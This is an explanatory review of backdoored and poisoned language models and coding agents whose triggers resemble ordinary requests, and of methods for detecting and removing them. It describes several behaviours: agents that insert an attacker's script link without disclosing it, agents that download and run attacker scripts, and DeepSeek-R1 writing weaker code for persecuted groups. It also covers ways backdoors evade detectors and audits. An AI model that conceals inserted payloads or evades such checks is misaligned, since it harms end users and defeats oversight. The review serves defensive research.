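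The table gives the number of developers whose finished program was insecure, with the number who had used the poisoned suggestion in brackets:

| Part of the program | No tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 (4) | 10 of 10 (9) |
| Encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 (3) | 8 of 10 (8) |
| Database query | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 (9) |
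| System command | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 (3) | 7 of 10 (7) |

The generation group kept 33 of 40 possible poisoned fragments, and the completion group kept 13. Most of the completion group started from code they had found on the web, and the tool made no suggestions when they pasted in a complete snippet, so the difference doesn't mean that they were more careful. One developer chose a secure encryption mode, ran into an unrelated error, and accepted the weak mode the tool suggested while trying to fix the error.

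People's stated opinions would have predicted the opposite result. In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly students, 50.8% said they trusted code from completion tools always or often, while only 12.2% said so of generation tools. They mostly doubted whether the code would work. Only three people gave security as a reason for distrust, and 91.9% of those who answered a follow-up question had never heard of poisoning attacks.

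The poisoning may not have caused any of the insecure code in the database query, since nine of ten developers without a tool made the same kind of mistake. The other parts show large differences, but the study has no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so it can't separate the effect of the poison from the effect of using an assistant at all. Ordinary assistants of that period also wrote insecure code. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 40% of GitHub Copilot's programs for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable.

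The amount of harm depends heavily on steps that nobody has measured, such as how often attackers exploit the weak code. Suppose that 1,000 developers use the poisoned generation tool and 300 of them ask for encryption code. In the study, 80% of the developers with that tool ended up with the weak encryption mode, which means that the tool suggested it and they accepted it. At that rate, 240 of the 300 programs would have the weakness. About 33 would have had it anyway, because one in nine developers without a tool also used the weak mode. If half of the 207 extra programs go into use and attackers exploit one in a hundred of those, the backdoor causes about one incident. If attackers exploit half of them, it causes about 52.

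### Are experts harder to fool?

Wu and Sang's strategy of sparing experts assumes that experts would notice the attack. Oh and colleagues' participants included 12 security specialists, four in each group, which allows a rough test. These are the shares of possible poisoned fragments that ended up in the finished programs:

| Background | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Other developers (6 per tool) | 4 of 24 (17%) | 22 of 24 (92%) |
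| Security specialists (4 per tool) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

The specialists did better with the generation tool and much worse with the completion tool. With so few people, and four fragments from each, neither difference is reliable. Most specialists said in interviews that they already knew about the security problems but had concentrated on making the program work. One explained, "I don't have time to ensure the secure coding". Oh and colleagues also warn that some specialists were unfamiliar with the relevant encryption rules.

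The researchers also found no statistically significant correlation between years of experience and the attack's success on any task. Of the developers with at least four years' experience, 3 of 16 used a secure encryption key, compared with 4 of 13 among the rest. (The paper gives the second figure as 69.23%, which is the share who did not use one.)

Yan, Wang and colleagues' study had only ten participants, with an average of 5.7 years of programming experience. Six had a background in security, and the other four were software developers who had taken security courses. Each participant used a poisoned model to build a small web application and then a clean model to build a chat server. The poisoned model inserted two weaknesses into the web application. Participants could look up anything online.

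All ten participants finished with both weaknesses in their programs. Nine accepted at least one of the two snippets unchanged. The tenth edited both because they were dissatisfied with how code from such tools worked, but left the weaknesses in place. The researchers had also disguised the weaknesses from automatic code scanners, so a company's later checks might have missed them too.

The paper reports no significant difference between participants with and without a security background, but this is weak evidence that the background makes no difference, because the groups were so small. All four people without a security background accepted a poisoned snippet unchanged, so the test could have reached the researchers' threshold only if at most one of the six with one had done the same. No participant removed a weakness, which is a more informative result.

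These findings weaken the case for sparing experts when the payload is a hidden weakness, because an attacker who did so would mainly lose victims. The earlier worked example assumed that half of the experts would notice such a weakness, and these studies suggest a much lower rate. Someone who does notice may not warn anyone. One specialist in Oh and colleagues' study, G7, recognised that the fixed encryption key was a problem and tried to replace it, but ran into errors and accepted the tool's key. G7 also rewrote the database query and added a filter to the system command, but the paper doesn't report that G7 or anyone else concluded that the tool was poisoned.

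Neither study used openly malicious code, so the results may not apply to it, and neither included people who can't program, the targets of Wu and Sang's attack. The closest substitutes are four developers in the generation group who had little confidence that they understood their own code. They pasted in what the tool suggested, checked that it ran, and kept all 16 of their poisoned fragments, while the other six developers kept 17 of 24. Two of the four were security specialists. People who can't read code at all would probably accept at least as much, but a study would need to test this with real novices.

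### Agents that run the code themselves

In both studies, a person had to choose to use the code. A coding agent can write code, run it and carry on with the task without anyone accepting the code, unless the surrounding software asks for approval. Newer experiments have mostly tested whether agents carry out the payload, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the human-participant studies with coding agents.

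*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an ordinary request. A chat template is a file distributed with an open model that arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. The attacker alters this file but not the model's weights. When a developer writes "make it production ready", the altered template silently adds an instruction from the attacker. In the demonstration, an agent reorganised a web application as asked, but also inserted a link to a script on the attacker's server. The agent didn't mention the link when it explained its changes.

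The harm in this case would fall on visitors to the finished website, whose browsers would run the attacker's script. They never see the model, so their skill makes no difference. The researchers ran five trials with the phrase and five without it. Even if all five trials with the phrase succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as about 48%.

A user's choice of software can also be a trigger. The agents in *Kerkoporta* produce the attacker's command in the standard format that models use to call tools, so the backdoor can work in different agent programs. An attacker could instead tie the backdoor to features of one program, which would limit the attack to people who use that program.

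### Microsoft's demonstrations

In November 2026, Microsoft published two pieces of research on backdoored agents. One of them, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), introduces Lazarus, a method that uses no poisoned training data. Lazarus changes fewer than ten rarely active neurons in a finished model so that the model outputs the attacker's command when a trigger appears.

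The attacker has to be able to change the model file. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026), that could be an insider, someone with a stolen account or whoever publishes a modified model on a public hub. These are the results for a harmless command that only printed a marker:

- On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, seven edited neurons produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of the sessions without it.
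- When the same model generated its text freely, the ASR was about 99%. In one set-up, the command also appeared in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger.
- On two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, the ASR ranged from 51% to 99.5%, depending on the set-up.

At an exposure rate of 0.14%, a company that ran 1,000 sessions a day would see the attacker's command more than once a day on average without any trigger. The Qwen models' pass rate without the trigger on Terminal-Bench, a test of agent tasks, fell from 46.59% to 42.05% after the edit that added the backdoor. Those percentages are consistent with 41 and 37 tasks out of 88, so the drop could be chance.

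The rates measure how often the model wrote the command, not how often an attack succeeded from start to finish. One demonstration went beyond writing the command. A backdoored agent, asked to repair a web server, worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a connection error, the agent downloaded a script and ran it with full privileges inside an isolated test environment. The script only displayed a banner, but it could have done anything the agent had permission to do.

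Nobody has to type a trigger such as a connection error, because it occurs during ordinary work. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions another example, a change of date during a routine task. But connection errors are so common that a backdoor that responded to every one would probably not stay secret for long.

The other paper, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), concerns attacks during post-training. It describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The attacker would need access to only one of the two.

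Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the Lazarus technique. According to Pogorelec, its advice includes giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting their network access and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. The first three measures limit the damage, while the fourth means that a person must again accept what the AI proposes. How well approval would work is unknown, but the developers in Oh and colleagues' study skimmed the code and checked only that it worked, which suggests that people may approve harmful actions without noticing.

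Individuals have built similar demonstrations. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence"), reports that the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear trained an open model to write vulnerable code in about an hour, for less than $100, with ten training examples. Antipov mentions no trigger and says the vulnerability appeared regularly, even in unfamiliar subject areas, so this may not strictly be a backdoor. He also describes a model built by David Kaplan of the company Origin, which secretly emailed data to an outsider when it worked on drug development. Its trigger is the user's line of work, as with the streaming and dementia-care terms in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, and the people who set it off are likely to hold valuable data.

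### Real attacks on users of AI tools

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of a backdoored language model harming its users. Several real attacks look similar at first sight, but the attackers tampered with something around the model:

- In June 2026, attackers used a compromised contributor account to add malicious configuration files to one of Microsoft's code repositories. According to the security company StepSecurity, the files ran code automatically when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool or code editor. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds.
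- In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding a planted instruction file in a customer's downloads folder. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, recounts that the file told a coding agent to install a known malicious package. Forever Security says that it stopped the agent before any code ran, and it couldn't determine how the file got there.
- Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an extension that carried the name of Anthropic's coding tool. The "backdoor" in the title is the traditional kind, a hidden way to log in to someone's computer.

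The June attack comes closest to a behavioural trigger, since developers open folders all day and opening one was enough to set it off. It also went further along the chain than any laboratory experiment. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* quotes Microsoft as saying it had restored all the repositories and notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the affected content. But the models in those coding tools worked as their developers had built them, and replacing them would not have removed the malicious files.

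These attacks may help explain why no backdoored model has been found. A planted file can reach developers immediately and needs no training, whereas the author of a poisoned model has to wait for people to adopt it and then trigger the backdoor themselves. But a model backdoor would also be harder to detect, because an investigator can read a malicious instruction in a configuration file but can't read a model's weights in the same way, and the code a successful backdoor produced would look like an ordinary mistake. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence that model backdoors are rare, but weak evidence that none has been used.

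### DeepSeek's code for politically sensitive groups

CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts touched on politically sensitive subjects. It tested the model on 50 coding tasks, varying the description of who the code was for. This description was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message.

DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added description and 27.2% of the time when the description was of a control system in Tibet, a relative increase of about 43%. According to Lawfare, a Western open model in the same comparison had a rate of 16% without the added descriptions, so DeepSeek-R1 was not unusually insecure to begin with.

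CrowdStrike tried 121 combinations of words and collected 250 answers for each by sending every task five times. The Tibet figure therefore represents 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than the baseline rate would produce. With so many combinations, a few differences of that size would appear by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't describe any correction for this. It does report statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in north-west China) and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China). Chance alone is unlikely to explain increases for several subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

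Another language model judged whether the code was secure, with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also rated. Errors at that rate would matter little if they were spread evenly, but they could distort the comparison if words such as "Uyghurs" in the code affected the model's ratings.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community, with member accounts and an administrators' panel. The model built a working site but left out the login checks, so anyone could open the panel and see the members' data. Every repetition of the test produced severe flaws, and 35% of the sites protected passwords badly or not at all. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws. The same flaw would also do more harm to the Uyghur community than to football fans, because people who face persecution have more to lose from a leak.

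DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. The model often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning and then replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from the weights. Users can see a refusal and look elsewhere, but the insecure website looked finished.

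CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training to meet them may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad. That association may then have affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. CrowdStrike didn't test this explanation, and its report includes no reply from DeepSeek.

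VentureBeat went further than the evidence when it wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" Chinese regulation, which suggests an intention that CrowdStrike thought unlikely. The size of the effect also fits a side effect better than a typical planted backdoor. Most of the backdoors in the experiments almost never produced their payload without the trigger and very often did with it, while the sensitive words raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of vulnerable code only moderately. An attacker could choose such a small difference to avoid attention, so the rates alone can't rule out a backdoor.

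## Detecting and removing backdoors whose triggers look ordinary

CrowdStrike could measure how often DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code, but could not tell whether anyone had planted that behaviour. Defenders can also examine a model's input and output text, its weights and its internal activity. Researchers designed most tools for this with triggers like "Quartz ledger" in mind, and many rely on the trigger being a fixed string.

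### Filters on what users type

ONION, an input filter, deletes each word of a request in turn and checks whether the rest becomes more natural. It measures this by perplexity, which for a text of m words is

PPL = P(text)^(−1/m)

where P is the probability that a small language model assigns to the text. Deleting "Quartz" from "Quartz ledger: What is the capital of Peru?" lowers the perplexity sharply, so the filter removes the word and breaks the trigger. Deleting a word from "I cannot write code" gains little or nothing, so the sentence stays.

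Wang and colleagues, who built ConfGuard, tested ONION on backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B. On chat requests, ONION stopped the payload 54% of the time when the trigger was a rare word, but only 7–9% when it was a sentence structure or a biblical or Shakespearean style. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, it stopped fewer than 4% of attacks even with rare words, so it is somewhat less effective against nonsense triggers than commonly thought. A similar filter left SABER's emphasised-word trigger working on most prompts.

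Scoring the whole request instead of single words helps in some cases. One such filter caught 63% of chat requests with the trigger's sentence structure and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. But the triggered sentences were written by paraphrasing software, whose output often reads oddly. Sentences people write themselves would stand out less. When they do stand out, for example because of grammar mistakes, a strict filter would mostly block people still learning the language.

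A service could also reword every request before the model reads it. Rewording nearly eliminated Long and colleagues' grammar trigger, but it can't remove a trigger that depends on the request's meaning. The length-limit backdoor from He and colleagues still worked 88% of the time after translation into Chinese and back.

### Watching the model's confidence

ConfGuard measures the model's confidence in each token it writes, without examining the input. If 10% of 10,000 training examples carry the same payload and training goes through the data three times, the model sees the payload 3,000 times but each clean answer only three times. It therefore learns to write the payload with consistently high confidence. In ordinary text, its confidence drops where several continuations are plausible.

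ConfGuard raises an alarm when the model gives its top choice a probability above 0.99 for more than ten tokens in a row. The check needs no second model and adds almost no time (5.44 seconds per answer instead of 5.42).

On Llama, ConfGuard caught 97.0–99.4% of payloads on average across three datasets and raised false alarms on 1.7–7.8% of clean requests. On Qwen, the average false alarm rate reached 18.6% on one dataset. Real triggers are uncommon, so false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If one request in a thousand produces the payload, the rates for chat requests on Llama (99.3% caught, 5.3% false alarms) would give about 990 correct alarms and 53,000 false ones per million requests.

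Wang and colleagues tested triggers based on style and sentence structure, and ConfGuard caught them as reliably as rare-word triggers. Its main limitation is the payload, which in every test was a fixed sentence or piece of code. It should therefore work against Wu and Sang's attack, although nobody appears to have tried it there. It may miss a slanted answer about a politician, because the wording changes each time and the model has no long string to memorise. Code may also cause extra false alarms, because even clean programs contain long predictable stretches.

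### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

A model's owner can also search for a backdoor before anyone uses it. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for text classifiers whose triggers have no fixed wording, such as a style, a sentence structure or patterns typical of machine-written text.

CLIBE makes a small change to the weights of one attention layer so that the model puts a few ordinary texts in the wrong category. It then measures how consistently the changed model puts other ordinary texts in that same category. In a clean model, the error doesn't extend to many other texts. A backdoored model already contains a mechanism for putting texts in the attacker's category, and the change tends to activate it. For a classifier with K categories, the defender repeats this for each of the K(K − 1) pairs of right and wrong category.

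CLIBE averaged an F1 score above 0.90, on a measure that has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed backdoors and false alarms. Zeng and colleagues found one model that probably contained a backdoor among 49 popular models from the Hugging Face hub.

These triggers resemble ordinary behaviour more than a nonsense phrase does, though none depends on what users reveal about themselves. Moving from classifiers to chatbots is a harder problem, because a defender can push a sentiment classifier towards each of its few categories in turn, but a chatbot has no such list. Zeng and colleagues extended the method to a text generator modified to produce toxic language, but pushing a model towards toxicity would probably not reveal a backdoor that inserts insecure code.

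Khilar's detector names part of the trigger without running the suspect model. It takes the difference between each weight matrix and the same matrix in a trusted model, ΔW, and measures how strongly that difference acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning changes the same directions whatever the model learns. Two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each score is compared with a handful of clean fine-tuned models:

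z(k) = (σ(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation

For the "Quartz ledger" backdoor, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. On two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

All the triggers were fixed phrases. The method scores one token at a time, so for Wu and Sang's sentence it could at best return a word like "code", and Khilar notes that it works least well on common tokens. A condition such as working for the government has no token of its own. Attackers can also hide from the detector without changing the training objective. When Khilar left the first 13 layers untrained and filled them with random noise of a normal size, the detector recovered none of the triggers and the backdoors worked as well as before.

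### Rebuilding the trigger from memorised text

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that works because poisoned models tend to memorise poisoned examples better than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often reproducing a poisoned training example, including the trigger.

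The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the strings that recur. It scores each string on three signs of a trigger: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the model writes without the string. It then adds the ten highest-scoring strings to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change.

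The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose payload was a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence). The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because fragments of it often activate the backdoor too. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

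Both triggers in these tests were fixed strings, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method is mainly for such triggers. However, one of the two, "Current year: 2024", could appear in an ordinary prompt.

Triggers defined by meaning are harder to detect. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried a version of the scanner's first step on a model with a backdoor that responds to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to the backdoor, probably because the poisoned examples had no common string for the model to memorise. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knew the payload, and searched the model's internal activity for conditions such as "the year is 2028". They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

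### Comparing a suspect model with an imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a detector that doesn't need a common string. It starts with a public model, the anchor, that the auditor believes to be clean. The auditor trains the anchor to imitate the suspect's internal activity on thousands of ordinary messages from WildChat. If h<sub>l</sub>(x) is the activity at layer l after a model has read prompt x, the training minimises the average over these prompts of

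Σ<sub>l</sub> ‖h<sub>l</sub>(x) in the imitation − h<sub>l</sub>(x) in the suspect‖²

If these messages don't contain the trigger, the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and scores each prompt by how much the two still differ:

score(x) = Σ<sub>l</sub> (1 − cosine similarity between the two activities at layer l)

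A high score means the suspect model processes the prompt in a way the imitation never learned. The suspect model doesn't write an answer during the test, so the auditor doesn't have to recognise a payload.

The researchers built four backdoors into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all with conditions that depend on meaning:

- When a user is in acute emotional distress, the model turns romantic and exploits their state.
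- When a user claims a federal government job and also asks for a view on policy, the model favours redistribution. Neither condition is enough alone.
- When a user writes something openly racist, the model answers with sexist content that isn't racist.
- When a user is obsessed with Harry Potter, the model quotes the villain Voldemort.

About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Another 5% nearly matched it but had normal answers, so the models had to learn the trigger condition fairly precisely.

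The test prompts came in 518 groups of ten, each on one theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them to cover ordinary requests, along with a few themes that the researchers had chosen for being close to a trigger. An auditor would read the highest-scoring groups and try to work out what they have in common. The ranking score in the table (nDCG) is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. The last two columns give the number of standard deviations by which prompts scored above ordinary ones:

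| Trigger | Ranking score (random order) | Ranking score, top ten groups | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional distress | 0.75 (0.28) | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal job and policy question | 0.62 (0.31) | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Open racism | 0.73 (0.28) | 0.54 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.78 (0.18) | 0.74 | 204.3 | 3.7 |

These are the best results so far on this kind of trigger. For the distress backdoor, an auditor could guess the trigger from the high-scoring groups, which included users who had just lost a parent (6.8), had a serious illness in the family (6.4) or were in a financial crisis (4.0).

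The government backdoor would be harder to work out. Questions about education policy scored 3.1 and claims to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0, so the two halves of the condition appeared separately and the auditor would have to think of combining them. The researchers treat the top 5% of groups as suspicious, which is about 26 of the 518. This cutoff would flag the same number of groups in a model with no backdoor.

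The method works on ordinary-looking triggers because prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score highly. An arbitrary string has no such neighbours. The method was tested on two models from other researchers that drop their safety rules when given a memorised string. It detected a problem with how they handled harmful requests but couldn't identify the string. It therefore complements scanners that look for fixed phrases.

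### Where the imitation method fails

In these four tests, the anchor was the model the researchers had made the suspects from. When they instead used Llama 3.1 8B as the anchor for two of the backdoors, the ranking score fell from about 0.75 to 0.39–0.48. For emotional distress, the top ten groups no longer included any relevant ones. An auditor who doesn't know which model a suspect was made from would face this problem.

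The method also did little better than chance on a released DeepSeek model that the researchers examined for political censorship (0.22, against 0.16 for random order). It did better on Qwen2.5, but they point out that the comparison can't show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows about the method can't evade it without weakening the backdoor. Their results support this, but a weaker backdoor may still be enough for the attacker. The researchers retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the anchor. In one version, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st, while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. That would be enough for a payload that steals data, which has to run only once. With a stronger penalty, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked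 only 13% of the time. The researchers tried this on one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

For behavioural triggers, the most serious limit is the assumption that ordinary messages don't contain the trigger. *The Model Plants the Trigger* reports that "python" appeared in 3.94% of WildChat's English-language rounds. At that rate, about 390 of the 10,000 messages used to train an imitation would contain it. If the suspect inserts a payload whenever someone mentions Python, the imitation may learn to do the same, and the difference between the models would disappear. Grammar mistakes and requests for short answers could have the same effect. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't measure how many triggered messages it takes for the imitation to learn the backdoor.

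They also didn't test triggers based on writing style or conversation length, and all their models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. They created every backdoor by fine-tuning. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that backdoors from pretraining may use a model's normal circuits instead of forming new ones, which would leave less unusual activity to find.

### How many random tests it takes

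Common triggers are easier to find by simply using the model. If a fraction p of test conversations meets the condition, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit,

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p:

| Share of tests that meet the condition | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

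A condition that combines two traits can be much rarer than either trait alone. If 2% of test conversations mention a federal job, 5% ask for a view on policy, and the two traits are independent, 0.1% do both.

Even when a test contains the trigger, the tester finds the backdoor only if the payload appears and they recognise it. With an attack success rate of 70% and a tester who recognises half of the payloads, a trigger in 1% of conversations needs 855 tests instead of 299. If the payload looks like an ordinary mistake, the tester may never recognise it from a single answer, however many tests they run.

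Some payloads can be detected only as a change in how often a model does something, such as how often DeepSeek-R1 writes vulnerable code. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 19% to 27.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 410 answers with the trigger condition and 410 without it. The tester must also know which condition to test.

### Testing the same request from different users

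A matched-pair test gives a model the same request with different descriptions of the user and compares the answers. The tester adds the suspected trigger conditions directly, so the test doesn't rely on them turning up by chance.

For example, a tester could take 20 programming requests and vary three things: the user's stated skill (none given, beginner or expert), the writing (fluent, informal or with a learner's mistakes) and the point in the conversation (the first message or the twelfth, which is late enough for a trigger that starts at turn nine). This produces 20 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 360 conversations. The user claims to be a beginner in 120 of them, and in 20 of those the user also makes a learner's mistakes and sends the request in the twelfth message, so the test covers even a trigger that requires all three conditions. If those conditions occurred independently in 3%, 10% and 10% of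 random conversations, a random test would need about 10,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including the combination at least once.

The tester then looks only at pairs in which one answer contains a suspected payload and the other doesn't. If the user's stated skill made no difference, the payload would be equally likely to appear in the beginner's answer or the expert's. With eight such pairs, it would appear only in the beginner's answers, or only in the expert's, about 0.8% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸). A tester who compares dozens of traits will eventually get a result like that by chance, so it needs to be repeated on new requests.

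Clean models also treat users differently, as unpoisoned DeepSeek-Coder did, so the tester should run the same pairs on an unpoisoned version of the model if one exists. It also helps to word each trait in several ways, because one sentence may trigger a backdoor when its paraphrases do not.

No list of traits to test is complete. Few testers would think to include favourite colour, which Williams and colleagues' model learned to use, or two technical terms from livestreaming. Even testing for the right trait may not reveal the backdoor. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen models to encourage users to commit extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician. The trigger was a user who already held extreme views of that kind. In the researchers' test conversations, the models did this about 70% of the time.

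They then audited the models with five kinds of prompt. The audits found nothing in 600 answers when the prompts used knowledge of the trigger but not the politician. When the prompts used knowledge of the politician but not the trigger, direct questioning found the behaviour 7–17% of the time.

Audits that know both the trigger and the politician can also produce false positives. In longer automated audits that used all this information, the smallest trained model behaved as intended in 40% of conversations, but its untouched version gave similar answers in 70%. Lamerton and Roger therefore also ran a matched test of the politician's name. With the five kinds of prompt, the 7B model favoured the right politician in 18% of answers and four others in 4–8%. Searching for both unknowns this way would take 200,000 conversations, assuming 100 possible triggers, 100 possible politicians and 20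 conversations for each combination.

### Removing a backdoor

The simplest response to a suspicious model is to stop using it. Repairing it is difficult, even after finding the trigger. Blocking the trigger phrase isn't enough, because substitute words also set off the backdoors in the tests for *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026). The paper's approach is to remove the neurons responsible for the backdoor.

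But the parts of a model that reveal a backdoor may not be the ones that make it work. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, while disabling certain others did suppress it. Similarly, Khilar found that the attack still succeeded 97% of the time after all the weights scanned by the detector were reset to their original values.

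General retraining has often failed to remove backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and training against deliberately provoked bad behaviour made them harder to detect. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues plant additional backdoors in the compromised model. This brings the unknown backdoor close to the planted ones in the model's internal activity. They then retrain the model to give normal answers. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to teach a poisoned model to state its trigger, which the defender can then use.

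There is little evidence on removing behavioural triggers. The method that worked on topic triggers in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* needed a clean copy of the model, and anyone who has a clean copy could use it instead of repairing the backdoored one.

### Safeguards that don't depend on the trigger

Checking where models and data come from works the same way whatever the trigger is. Microsoft, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), points out that ordinary malware scanning can find malicious code in a model's files, whereas a backdoor is a behaviour stored in the weights. A checksum proves that a download is the file its publisher released, but not that the publisher trained the model honestly. Records of who supplied the data and who ran the training at least narrow down who could have planted a backdoor.

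Developers can also inspect the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations from each of their mixtures. With 12.5% of the data poisoned, it gave its highest level of concern to seven conversations, five of which were poisoned. With 3.125% poisoned, one of the three it rated that highly was poisoned. A single confirmed example is enough to start an investigation, but at 12.5% about 12 of the 100 conversations would be poisoned, so the highest rating missed more than half. These examples also openly encouraged violence, and a reversed comparison in a programming answer would look far more innocent.

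Sampling can easily miss poisoned documents when they are rare. If 250 documents in a million are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has only a 2.5% chance of containing one, and the monitor would have to read everything to be sure of finding them all.

Organisations can also review and scan all generated code, whoever asked for it, so that detection doesn't depend on the user's skill. In the earlier worked example, a backdoor that attacked only novices lasted 83 replies on average. It would last about 3 replies if a scanner caught half of the openly malicious programs and someone acted on its warnings.

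Hidden weaknesses are harder to catch, as Yan, Wang and colleagues showed by disguising weaknesses from automatic scanners. Testing the program's behaviour would catch a reversed comparison, which no security scanner checks for. If a model reviews the code, it should be a different model from the one that wrote it.

The remaining measure is to limit what generated code can do when it runs. Two of Wu and Sang's payloads, which upload the user's information and download malware, fail in an isolated environment without network access. Limits on time and memory would stop the payload that starts useless processes. These restrictions need to be the default, since the people the attack targets are the least likely to set them up. Isolating a program during testing does not protect it from a hidden weakness once it is in use.

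Scanning and isolation don't protect someone who asks about a politician or confides in a chatbot after a bereavement, because the harmful output is text rather than code. A service could send such requests to a second model from an unrelated developer and look for large differences between the answers. That would roughly double the cost, and the answers might differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.
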